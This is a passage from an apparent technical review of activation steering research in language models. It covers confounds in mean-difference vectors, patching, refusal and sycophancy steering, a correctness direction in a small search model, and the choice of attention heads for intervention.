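Here $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of other classes and $r$ is a weight. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions in which the target class scatters most relative to the other classes. The steering vector is the projection of $\delta_t$ onto their span.

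For example, let the first coordinate be the concept and the second the topic, with $\delta_t = (1, 3)$ and no spread within the target class. The cosine with the topic is 0.95. If the other classes have an average scatter of 4 along the topic and none along the concept, then for $r = 5$

$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 - 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.23). Projecting $\delta_t$ onto it gives (1.62, 0.38), and the cosine with the topic falls to 0.23. But with $r = 1$, the penalty is too small and the cosine is still 0.88, so the method depends on a suitable weight.

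These are the scores on the skewed data:

| Vector | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Difference from the grand mean | 0.306 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction removed | 0.583 |

The last row is a benchmark for what a correction could achieve. It uses the topic labels to find the topic's unit direction $g$ and removes it exactly, giving $\delta_t - g(g^{\top}\delta_t)$. The covariance method closed about 86% of the gap between the uncorrected vector and the benchmark vector, and its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic. On the natural mix, removing the known direction scored 0.018 above the uncorrected vector, but with ten concepts this difference may be noise.

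The covariance method also improved steering on data with no planted confound. Across all 50 concepts that Xenos and colleagues used from AxBench, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.48 with an ordinary mean difference and 0.84 with the covariance method. Part of the gain came from tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept, parameters that an ordinary mean difference doesn't have, but the score was still 0.70 with both fixed. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.03.

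Even without the projection, subtracting the grand mean worked better than subtracting AxBench's shared negatives. A possible reason, based on AxBench's design but not tested by Xenos and colleagues, is that nearly all the classes in the grand mean consist of responses written by GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting the grand mean should therefore remove most of that model's style, whereas subtracting the shared negatives leaves it in.

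The correction can only remove what varies in the other classes. If the target's examples were all bulleted lists and no other class contained any, the method would treat lists as part of the concept. For the same reason, it probably couldn't have repaired the logic vector. With two pools, the grand mean lies halfway between their means, so $\delta_1 = -\delta_2$ and both scatter matrices contain the same $\delta\delta^{\top}$ term. At $r = 1$ the two terms cancel, leaving only the difference in spread within the pools. Every answer in a pool has the same label, so the label would add nothing to either pool's spread and the correction wouldn't remove it.

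### Remedies and what each one needs

Matched pairs are the simplest protection against topic and style confounds. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each vector from about 50 pairs, each of which uses the same prompt and template twice, once with the behavior expressed and once with it suppressed. Before using the prompt sets, it also requires that steering a behavior change the score for that behavior by at least 1.5 times the largest effect between different behaviors.

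Matching works only if the negative example really lacks the behavior. AxBench could assume this for concepts like a landmark, which a model seldom mentions unprompted. Hundia and colleagues tried a similar procedure, in which a language model edits an ordinary response to add the behavior, and found that the ordinary response might already be sycophantic or short-sighted. In one pair, the question offers a choice between one chocolate cake today and two in two days. The positive response picks the cake today, but the negative one says only that a language model can't eat cake, instead of choosing to wait. Hundia and colleagues got better vectors from pairs whose two responses were at opposite ends of the behavior.

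Matching the pools on wording cannot remove the label confound, because the label is the model's answer and changes with success. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the pools by class, and the earlier formula shows why that should work. On entailment problems, a right answer has $y = -1$ and a wrong one has $y = 1$, so the difference is $r - 2u$. Averaging this with the $r + 2u$ from contradiction problems leaves $r$. However, entailment problems that the model gets wrong are hard to find. Llama missed only about 30 of the 11,427, so a researcher would have to induce failures, perhaps with misleading examples, and that could add a new confound.

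An easier control is to vary which letter stands for which answer. If "A" means contradiction in half of the prompts and entailment in the other half, the direction for the letter cancels out of the mean difference, but the direction for the model's verdict remains. The resulting vector could still push every problem toward a verdict of contradiction, whichever letter expresses it, so the pools would also need to be balanced by verdict.

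Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested where models represent the chosen option and where they represent its letter. They trained probes on four-option science questions, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in order. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes still identified the position of the correct option but not its new letter. In the late layers, near the point of answering, they identified the new letter but not the position. A mean difference taken at the answer position in a late layer is therefore especially likely to pick up the letter.

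Projection removes a known confound from a finished vector. It worked for the planted topic, whose direction came from labeled examples. For labels, Yuan and Vlachos propose removing the vector's component along the label directions in the unembedding matrix, but they don't report testing this. It would stop the vector from directly affecting the label logits, though later layers could still turn what remains into a preference for one label. It would also remove part of the target direction if that overlaps with the label directions.

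Splitting the vector may reveal a confound the researcher hasn't identified. Hiramatsu and colleagues paired each activation on a medical token with the most similar one from the general text, subtracted, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network learns to rebuild each difference from a few of its stored directions, 16 in this case. For Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, four of the directions passed their filters, covering cell signaling, treatment, disease and research findings. Each had a more consistent effect across instructions than the full vector, with average similarities of 0.25 to 0.38 against 0.21. Hiramatsu and colleagues also filtered randomly chosen differences in the same way and found that the filtering accounts for some of that improvement.

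All of these remedies need a test that separates the target from the suspected confound. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) gives a general method, written for sycophancy benchmarks. It adds the condition that the original design left out and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, so that each of the two features can vary while the other stays the same. Cross-rule transfer partly achieves this, because on the entailment rules a correct answer no longer coincides with the label "contradiction".

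Ding and Zhang (2026) got a more favorable result from a test of this kind in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about causes in which the evidence agreed with common sense, then applied it to questions in which the two conflicted, such as one about a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The probe therefore can't just have been reading the answer the model was about to give. But the models might not use what the probe found when they answer, since changing the activation along the corresponding direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

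### Would patching have caught the label or the topic?

Neither Yuan and Vlachos nor Xenos and colleagues ran activation patching on their contrasts, so any claim about what the results would have been is an inference from how patching works.

Patching would probably have missed the label confound. The obvious experiment copies activations from a contradiction problem that the model answered correctly into a run that ends in "entailment", and scores the result by the logit of "contradiction" minus the logit of "entailment". Any component that carries the chosen answer raises this score, whether or not it contributed to the reasoning. Patching would therefore rank the confound near the top, as in the two-component example, where the topic raised the score.

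Ding and Zhang's own patching result is open to this doubt. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced the last token's whole state at layer 27 with the state from a matched question that agreed with common sense. This corrected 57.1% of the answers, a much higher rate than in their controls. But layer 27 is at the very end of the model, where the state largely determines the next token, so the patch may have copied the matched question's answer without capturing how the model reached it.

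Better prompts would let patching separate the label from the verdict. Wong and colleagues patched with two kinds of altered prompt, one that changes the correct option's letter and one that changes its content. The same idea could apply to the logic problems. If "A" means contradiction in the source prompt and "B" means contradiction in the target prompt, copying a component that carries the letter would raise "A", and copying one that carries the verdict would raise "B". Patching at earlier positions, before the model writes its label, would also help separate reasoning from output.

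Patching is more useful against the topic confound. Suppose the concept is fishing vocabulary, most of the examples are about cooking, and the score is the probability of words such as "bait" and "reel". Cooking should hardly affect that score, though a topic such as boats would. But a component that represents both fishing and cooking would also rank highly, and averaging its outputs would bring cooking back into the vector, much as function vectors kept the format of the prompts they came from. Patching along a single direction could also work through a dormant pathway, a kind of problem that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) aims to detect.

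Control pairs like those of Tanyel and Ayvaz, in this case with different topics but the same concept, would test directly for a topic confound. They would also help the mean-difference method, because their average difference estimates the topic direction that a projection has to remove.

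## Refusal and reasoning correctness: testing whether a mean difference drives behavior

Yuan and Vlachos's vector, built from right and wrong answers, changed the model's output, but only by forcing a label. Other vectors separate two sets of prompts very well but have no useful effect when added to the model's activations. Adding a mean difference can reliably produce refusal, the best-known example, but has so far failed to produce correct reasoning, at least in a small model where researchers searched thoroughly for such a vector.

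### How a refusal vector reaches the output

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers computed a mean-difference vector between harmful and harmless requests. When they added it at every token, the models refused 97% to 100% of harmless requests, compared with almost none without the vector.

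Cheng and colleagues used patching to find which model components an existing steering vector acts through, whereas other studies use it to choose which heads to steer. Both runs use the same prompt, but only the source run is steered. At each position in the steered response, the score $F$ is the logit of the token that the steered model prefers minus the logit of the token that the unsteered model would prefer there. They average $F$ over the positions where the two models prefer different tokens, which extends patching from a single token to a whole response.

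They score the connections between components, using a more careful version of attribution patching:

$$\mathrm{IE}(u \to v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_v F\!\left(h + \tfrac{i}{10}\,s\right)$$

Here $u$ is the output of the earlier component, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of the later component, $h$ is the unsteered residual stream at the steering layer and $s$ is the steering vector. Averaging over ten strengths reduces the estimate's error, as Zhang and Wang's smaller steps do.

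To test a circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Circuits containing 8% to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference. In Gemma, this took about 900 of 8,790 connections. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect on their own.

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer, one to make the desired responses more likely and the other to make the model prefer them to opposite responses. The three vectors in each model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. The larger of two circuits usually contained at least 90% of the smaller one's connections.

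Two analyses can therefore find rather different directions and still identify the same later components as important. But the three vectors are not fully independent, because some of the training responses came from a model steered with the mean difference. Cheng and colleagues also did not trace a vector for any other behavior, so part of the shared circuit may transmit the effect of any vector that strongly changes the response, not just those related to refusal.

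### Why attention scores mattered so little

An attention head computes scores that determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and values that determine what it takes. To test the scores, Cheng and colleagues ran the unsteered model at every step, saved its attention scores and used them in the steered run. This cost an average of 8.83 percentage points of steering performance over two test sets. On harmless requests, the average loss was about 6 points. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the steered models refused:

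| What they blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| All changes to attention scores | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| All changes to attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP blocks | 71% | 47% | 38% |

The small role of the scores partly follows from how they steered. Let $a_j$ be the share of a head's attention that goes to token $j$, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. If every token contains the same added vector $s$, then, leaving out normalization, the head's output directly gains

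$$\sum_j a_j\,(sW) = sW$$

because the shares add up to 1. The head copies the same thing wherever it attends. With normalization included, the scores affect only the size of this contribution. A vector added at a single token, such as a function vector, might depend much more on the scores, since later tokens receive it only from heads that attend to that position.

Cheng and colleagues also multiplied $sW$ by the model's final matrix to see which words each head's contribution promotes. One Gemma head promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", while others promoted words about harm, such as "malignant". A contrast between harmful and harmless requests should produce this mixture, because harm and refusal change together. Cheng and colleagues selected these examples from each head's top 20 words, so they are only illustrative.

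They could set 85% to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped more between the three vectors than expected by chance. Cosine similarity counts every coordinate, including the many that hardly affect the output, which helps explain how vectors with low cosine similarities can have similar effects.

### Controls for the size and direction of a vector

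Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction to a model's activations can change what the model writes. Researchers therefore compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), to test whether the effect needs a particular direction. In that study's 2,048-dimensional residual stream, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically only about 0.02, so the comparison gives little evidence about directions that partly overlap with the steering vector.

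Comparisons between models need another adjustment, because the residual stream is much longer in some models and layers than in others. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of that length:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. In the same study, the vector for one concept must favor that concept over another, the vector for the other concept must do the reverse, and random vectors must favor neither.

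Vectors of equal length can still disrupt the model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts, measured by the KL divergence $\kappa$, which records how far the next-token probabilities move from their original values. For a small intervention $cv$,

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^{\top}Mv, \qquad \Delta F \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{g \cdot v}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}}$$

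where $M$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the behavior score. Once $\kappa$ is fixed, a vector can have a larger effect on the behavior only by aligning better with $g$ for the amount of disruption it causes.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied several of these controls to mean-difference vectors for seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 109 steering settings, the vectors shifted the probability of the intended multiple-choice answer by an average of 0.124. The average shift was close to zero for random vectors of the same length, random vectors matched by KL divergence, and vectors computed after reversing each contrast pair with probability one half.

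Reversing pairs seems like the strictest control, because it keeps the same texts and the same calculation. But Luo and colleagues found that the resulting vectors often resemble the original. For a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, a quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The spread of these similarities is roughly

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of }(d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of }\lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

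where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the direction of the real mean difference. The number of pairs drops out, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. If most pairs differ along one shared direction, random signs leave some of that direction in the average, and rescaling the vector to full length makes it prominent again.

About half of these vectors point the opposite way from the original, so their average effect should be close to zero even if many are nearly identical to the original. Raj's average for this control is therefore weak evidence, and the two random-vector controls are stronger evidence. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the real vector had an effect of 4.23, compared with a 95th percentile of 2.35 for random directions and 4.12 for the reversed-pair vectors. Four of the 320 reversed-pair vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all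 four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with it. So the real vector clearly has a larger effect than unrelated directions, but this test can't establish that its exact direction matters more than similar ones.

A single random direction is not enough either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 points at twice that strength.

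A vector that passes these controls on multiple-choice questions may not have the same effect in ordinary text. Raj had a language model rate free responses to 24 prompts for refusal, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering toward refusal, so steering did not increase refusal. Cheng and colleagues' vector, however, made models refuse nearly everything. Raj derived the vector by comparing answer options, while Cheng and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests. Raj also limited the steering strength to protect scores on three benchmarks, and used prompts that already drew a fair amount of refusal. Any of these could explain the different results.

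### A correctness direction that does not improve reasoning

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a direction that would make a model reason correctly. Their task, ChainSearch, comes from the numbers round of the game show Countdown. The model receives six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target, using each at most once. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might multiply 6 by 75 to get 450 and fail to reach 425 from there. It can then write BACK to return to the original numbers, and compute 10 × 50 − 75.

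They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on written searches of this kind. It solves 71% of new problems, so there are many successes and failures to compare. The rules of the game also make it possible to check exactly, at every step, whether the target is still reachable without going back. Each activation therefore gets two labels, one for whether the target is reachable at that step and one for whether the final answer is correct.

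Early in the search, probes could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

To see whether the direction stays the same during a search, Nwadike and colleagues scaled the directions from $K$ token positions to length 1 and computed

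$$\frac{K\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p=1}^{K} u_p \right\rVert^2 - 1}{K - 1}$$

which equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs of positions. Mean-difference directions were more stable than probe directions or directions trained to produce correct answers, especially at attention heads. By the usual standards, these heads looked like promising places to steer.

Steering at these heads did not consistently help. In the best results on 256 test problems, steering with the mean difference corrected five answers and made four correct answers wrong, while steering with the trained vector corrected five and made three wrong. Steering with probe directions at all 22 available heads corrected three and made seven wrong. Heads where the mean difference separated successes from failures did no better than random heads, measured by either the final answer or the reachability of the next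 state. Reversing the vector's sign made no consistent difference.

The vectors changed the length of the model's searches and how often it backtracked. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The problem was therefore not simply that the vectors were too weak.

One likely reason is that a signal that a search is failing doesn't identify the move that would fix it. A refusal vector can push toward much the same opening words on every prompt, but the correct move differs from problem to problem, and one fixed vector can't favor all of them. Adding an activation that represents "on track" might even do harm, by making the model less likely to go back when the target is out of reach from the current numbers. Nwadike and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

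### What the ChainSearch result can rule out

The tests were large enough to rule out a big improvement but not a small one. On 256 problems, five corrections and four losses give a net gain of one correct answer, with a rough 95% range from five fewer to seven more. The model gets about 74 of the 256 problems wrong without steering, so a useful repair should have been easy to see, but an improvement of one or two percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Nwadike and colleagues also appear to have chosen some steering strengths using only 16 validation problems per setting, so they probably missed the best ones.

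The trained vector is a useful control because it is trained directly to produce correct answers. However, training keeps the model's existing search fixed and makes a correct final expression more likely after it, while in the test the model writes a new search. When the existing search failed, training rewards an answer that the search never found, which may not train the vector to improve the search.

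A four-layer model trained on one game may also represent correctness differently from a large language model. Nwadike and colleagues cite work in which steering habits such as reflecting or switching approaches raised accuracy in larger models. A direction for a useful habit can therefore improve reasoning even if a direction for correctness does not.

Some evidence suggests that the gap extends beyond small models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that medical language models contained readable signals of correctness, but adding a fixed vector did not correct their failures. Erasing the signal, however, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the models seem to depend on something in that direction.

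The direction that best predicts a behavior can be a poor choice for steering it, even where steering works. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied prompts in which two formatting instructions conflict, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain text. A single probe trained on four kinds of conflict steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less well than the average of four separate probes, although the two directions were similar.

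### An edited state that the model uses

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of a mean difference that later computation clearly uses. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit whose value depends on the order of the moves.

The researchers computed the average residual stream at this bit's token for each value of the bit. They used the differences between these averages, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace, to flip the bit inside the model without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, which would not happen if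 the vector merely favored one answer.

A probe could also read the bit perfectly at that token in the untrained model and in a model trained only on final answers, but in those models the same edit left the next state at chance. Only the model trained to write out its states used the bit.

### Full patches against function vectors

Shih and colleagues then tested whether function vectors work by recreating a natural state. They used two in-context learning tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt has ten examples, with either correct or shuffled answers. All interventions act at the last token of a shuffled prompt, and the score measures how much they raise the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one.

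The reference patch replaces the last token's state with the state from the correct prompt, at the steering layer and every later layer. The average gain from this patch counts as 1, and the other gains are expressed as fractions of it.

| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Function vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
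| Correct state at the steering layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Mean difference, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" means the length of the difference between the correct and shuffled states at the steering layer. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the median difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect, so their usual effect does not come from restoring the state that a correct prompt would produce at that layer.

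The direction could still matter at natural size, even though its measured effect there is near zero. In Qwen, the vector may have a weak effect per unit of length, since multiplying 0.007 by 77 gives about 0.54, which matches the effect at full size. However, the measurement at natural size is too uncertain to establish proportional scaling. In Llama, the same calculation gives only about 0.43, roughly half of the observed effect.

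The patch at every remaining layer, which sets the reference score of 1, was almost certain to work because it includes the last layer. It provides a scale for comparison but, like Ding and Zhang's late-layer patch, doesn't locate the task. The failure of the one-layer patch is also limited evidence, because later heads can still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier positions and undo the correction at the last token.

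The comparison vectors had different effects in the two models. In Llama, only the task's own function vector worked. In Qwen, a function vector from another task did slightly better than the right one, although the intervals overlap, and the enlarged mean difference did about as well. The random vector was much weaker. If it had been the only control, the Qwen function vector would have wrongly appeared specific to its task. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so the difference may be due to the tasks as much as the models.

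In another test, they assigned arbitrary labels to the right and wrong answers and then swapped the labels. Without steering, the models mostly followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not switch with the labels. The vector therefore doesn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

### Readable features and influential ones

A probe direction can combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The model was told to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as true or false. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would predict fewer than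 one.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Some of this advantage is expected because the gradient helped select the shared features. Of the model's answers to 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and four changed from "False" to "True". The shared features therefore affect which word the model is more likely to output, but removing them did not make the model more accurate.

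An image model shows the opposite mismatch, strong influence with poor readability. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. It also has a CLS token, which collects information from the whole image and is used to make the final prediction.

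In one experiment, the source image contains objects A and B, and the target image contains only A. Copying B's early-layer activation into the empty place in the target changes the count from one to two. Copying A's middle-layer activation has the same effect, which is more surprising because A looks identical in both images. The reverse patch lowers the count from two to one. By the middle layers, the tokens for A must therefore carry some information about the rest of the image.

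Probes trained to read the total count from these object tokens were much less accurate in the middle layers than in the final layers, where accuracy exceeded 90%. But patching the object tokens in the final layers no longer changed the prediction. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the prediction only in layers near the end.

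| Token and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. If so, later layers would overwrite a patch to the CLS token, much as later heads in a language model can undo a one-layer patch at the last token. By the final layers, the information has been moved, and the object tokens no longer affect the output.

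The middle-layer object tokens may carry a usable signal despite the poor probe accuracy. The probes had to choose among ten counts, while the main patching test needed only the difference between one and two. A signal as simple as "there are other objects" could be enough to change the answer under patching but not enough for a probe to identify the count. Consistent with this explanation, when the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the shared rectangle's activation raised the count to two but never to three. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. A researcher who chose layers by how well probes could read the count would have missed the object tokens at the layers where they influenced the answer.

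## Choosing where to intervene: refusal, sycophancy, verse and stored facts

Researchers who steer language models have to choose which of hundreds or thousands of attention heads to intervene on. Patching is the obvious alternative to choosing them by probe accuracy, but it requires a score for the model's output, and no single token shows whether a response is a poem, a refusal or honest criticism.

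### Scoring a whole response

In February 2026, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proposed Generative Causal Mediation, which scores entire responses. It starts from two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" The model answers both, and the researchers save the answers. They then return to the prose prompt, replace one head's activation with its value from the verse prompt, and compute how likely the model would be to write each saved answer:

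$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = \log P(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, h \leftarrow h_{\text{verse}}) - \log P(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, h \leftarrow h_{\text{verse}})$$

Here $p$ is a prompt and $r$ a saved response. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so small effects add up. If a patch makes each of 100 tokens in the poem 1% more likely, the score rises by about 1. The formula leaves out the unpatched run, which the usual indirect effect includes. Including it would subtract the same amount from every head's score, so the ranking would not change.

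The researchers wrote 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks:

- For refusal, one prompt asks for something harmless and the other for something harmful, such as planting a flower or planting a bomb. The aim is to make the model refuse harmless requests.
- For sycophancy, the user shows the model a haiku, says they love it or hate it, and asks for a critique. The aim is to get more criticism when the user loves the poem.
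- For verse, the two prompts ask for prose or verse, and the aim is to turn prose answers into poems.

The verse pairs isolate the behavior best, because both prompts ask the same question. In the refusal pairs, the topic changes along with the harm. A head that carries the word "bomb" could raise the probability of a saved refusal that mentions bombs, even if the head has nothing to do with refusing. The changed word is different in every pair, so its effect should partly cancel in a mean difference, but it can still contribute to each pair's patching score.

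### Five rankings and three ways to steer

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked heads in five ways. Besides activation patching, they used attribution patching, which estimates the same effect from gradients, and knockouts, which set a head's output to zero on the original prompt and require no contrasting prompt. The two baselines were random selection and probes. They trained a probe classifier on each head's activation at the last token of the prompt and response, then ranked heads by how accurately the classifier identified the concept.

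They then steered the top-ranked heads in one of three ways. The first adds the mean difference in activation between the contrasting and original prompts to each head. The second replaces each head's activation with its average on the contrasting prompts. Both multiply the vector by a strength factor. The third, representation fine-tuning, trains a small edit at each head to make the desired response more likely.

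The models were SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B. For every combination of model, task, ranking and steering method, the researchers tried 10 steering strengths and 12 shares of attention heads, from 1% to 100%, for a total of 16,200 settings. Another language model rated the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got the top rating for the concept, for relevance and for fluency.

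| How they chose heads | What the ranking measures | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of copying in the contrasting activation | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | Gradient estimate of that effect | 0.40 |
| Probes | How well a classifier reads the concept | 0.34 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | Effect of setting the head to zero | 0.26 |

Knockouts probably do badly because of the prompt they start from. On a prose prompt, a head that would carry a request for verse has nothing to carry, so removing it changes little. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, the July 2025 workshop version of the work, reported that all three variants of the method beat the baselines. In the fuller set of experiments, only the two that copy in or estimate a contrasting activation did.

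How much a good ranking helped depended on the steering method. The researchers compared the three patching-based and knockout rankings with baselines in 18 cases, one for each combination of three models, three tasks and two baselines. With mean-difference steering, at least one of the three rankings was significantly better than the baseline in 94% of cases. The figure was 78% for overwriting and 44% for trained edits. This standard is generous because there are three chances to beat the baseline.

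SOLAR shows how much the steering method can matter. These are its average success rates:

| Task and steering method | Activation patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, mean difference | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy, mean difference | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verse, mean difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Refusal, overwriting | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy, overwriting | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
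| Verse, overwriting | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

For verse, heads chosen by patching responded to a mean difference about three times as often as heads chosen by a probe. With overwriting, the probe-chosen heads responded more often. A ranking of heads is therefore a good guide for only some kinds of intervention, even within one model and task.

These averages cover the whole grid, including strengths that are far too weak or too strong, so a ranking can have the highest average because it works over a wider range of settings, even if its best setting is no better. With mean-difference steering, the best setting reached at least 94% success in every model and task except refusal in SOLAR, where it reached 64%. Knockouts were the worst ranking on average but gave the best setting for refusal in OLMo and for verse in Qwen. The table of best settings leaves out probes and random heads, so it doesn't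 show how close they came. The very small p-values for the overall comparison (around $10^{-43}$ against probes) overstate the evidence because the test treats 3,240 settings as independent observations, when many differ only by one step in strength on the same 50 prompts.

### When the choice of heads matters less

For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads was enough to succeed on every one of the original prompts. But sycophancy was also the task that carried over worst to new prompts. The researchers took the best ranking for each model and task, steered with the mean difference, and tested it on other datasets:

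| Task | New prompts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless instructions from Alpaca | 40–80% |
| Verse | Creative writing prompts from Reddit | 20–80% |
| Sycophancy | Experts stating opinions about language processing | 10–30% |

The contrast may explain the poor transfer. Every sycophancy pair swaps "love" for "hate", so the vector may mostly represent the user's dislike of the poem. Many heads could carry that information, and it would lead the model to criticize a haiku. It would be less useful when an expert states a view on a research question and the model should disagree. The judge's question may not suit the new prompts either, because it is about which response points out more flaws, not whether the model agrees with the user.

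Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried adding the mean difference to every head at its natural size. This worked about as well as steering a chosen few on the original prompts, and often on the new ones, depending on the model and task, but it sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant. They suggest that choosing heads carefully may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they haven't tested this.

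Steering only a few heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores fell as steering became more successful, and the rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to lower them the most. Steering all heads at natural size lowered them only a little, probably because a small set of heads has to be steered much more strongly. The best mean-difference settings used strengths of 6 to 10, which takes those heads well outside their normal range.

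### Trained edits at random heads

The probe baseline comes from inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-created it in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and keeps the 16 heads with the highest accuracy. As the model writes, it adds a vector to each of these heads:

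$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output, $u_h$ is the direction of the mean difference, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

With these vectors, the probe-chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size, many of which had no noticeable effect. This advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers, which weakens the evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. The trained edits worked far better than the mean differences, and for both chosen and random heads they came close to the results of training the attention output weights in every layer. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked as well as the full training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

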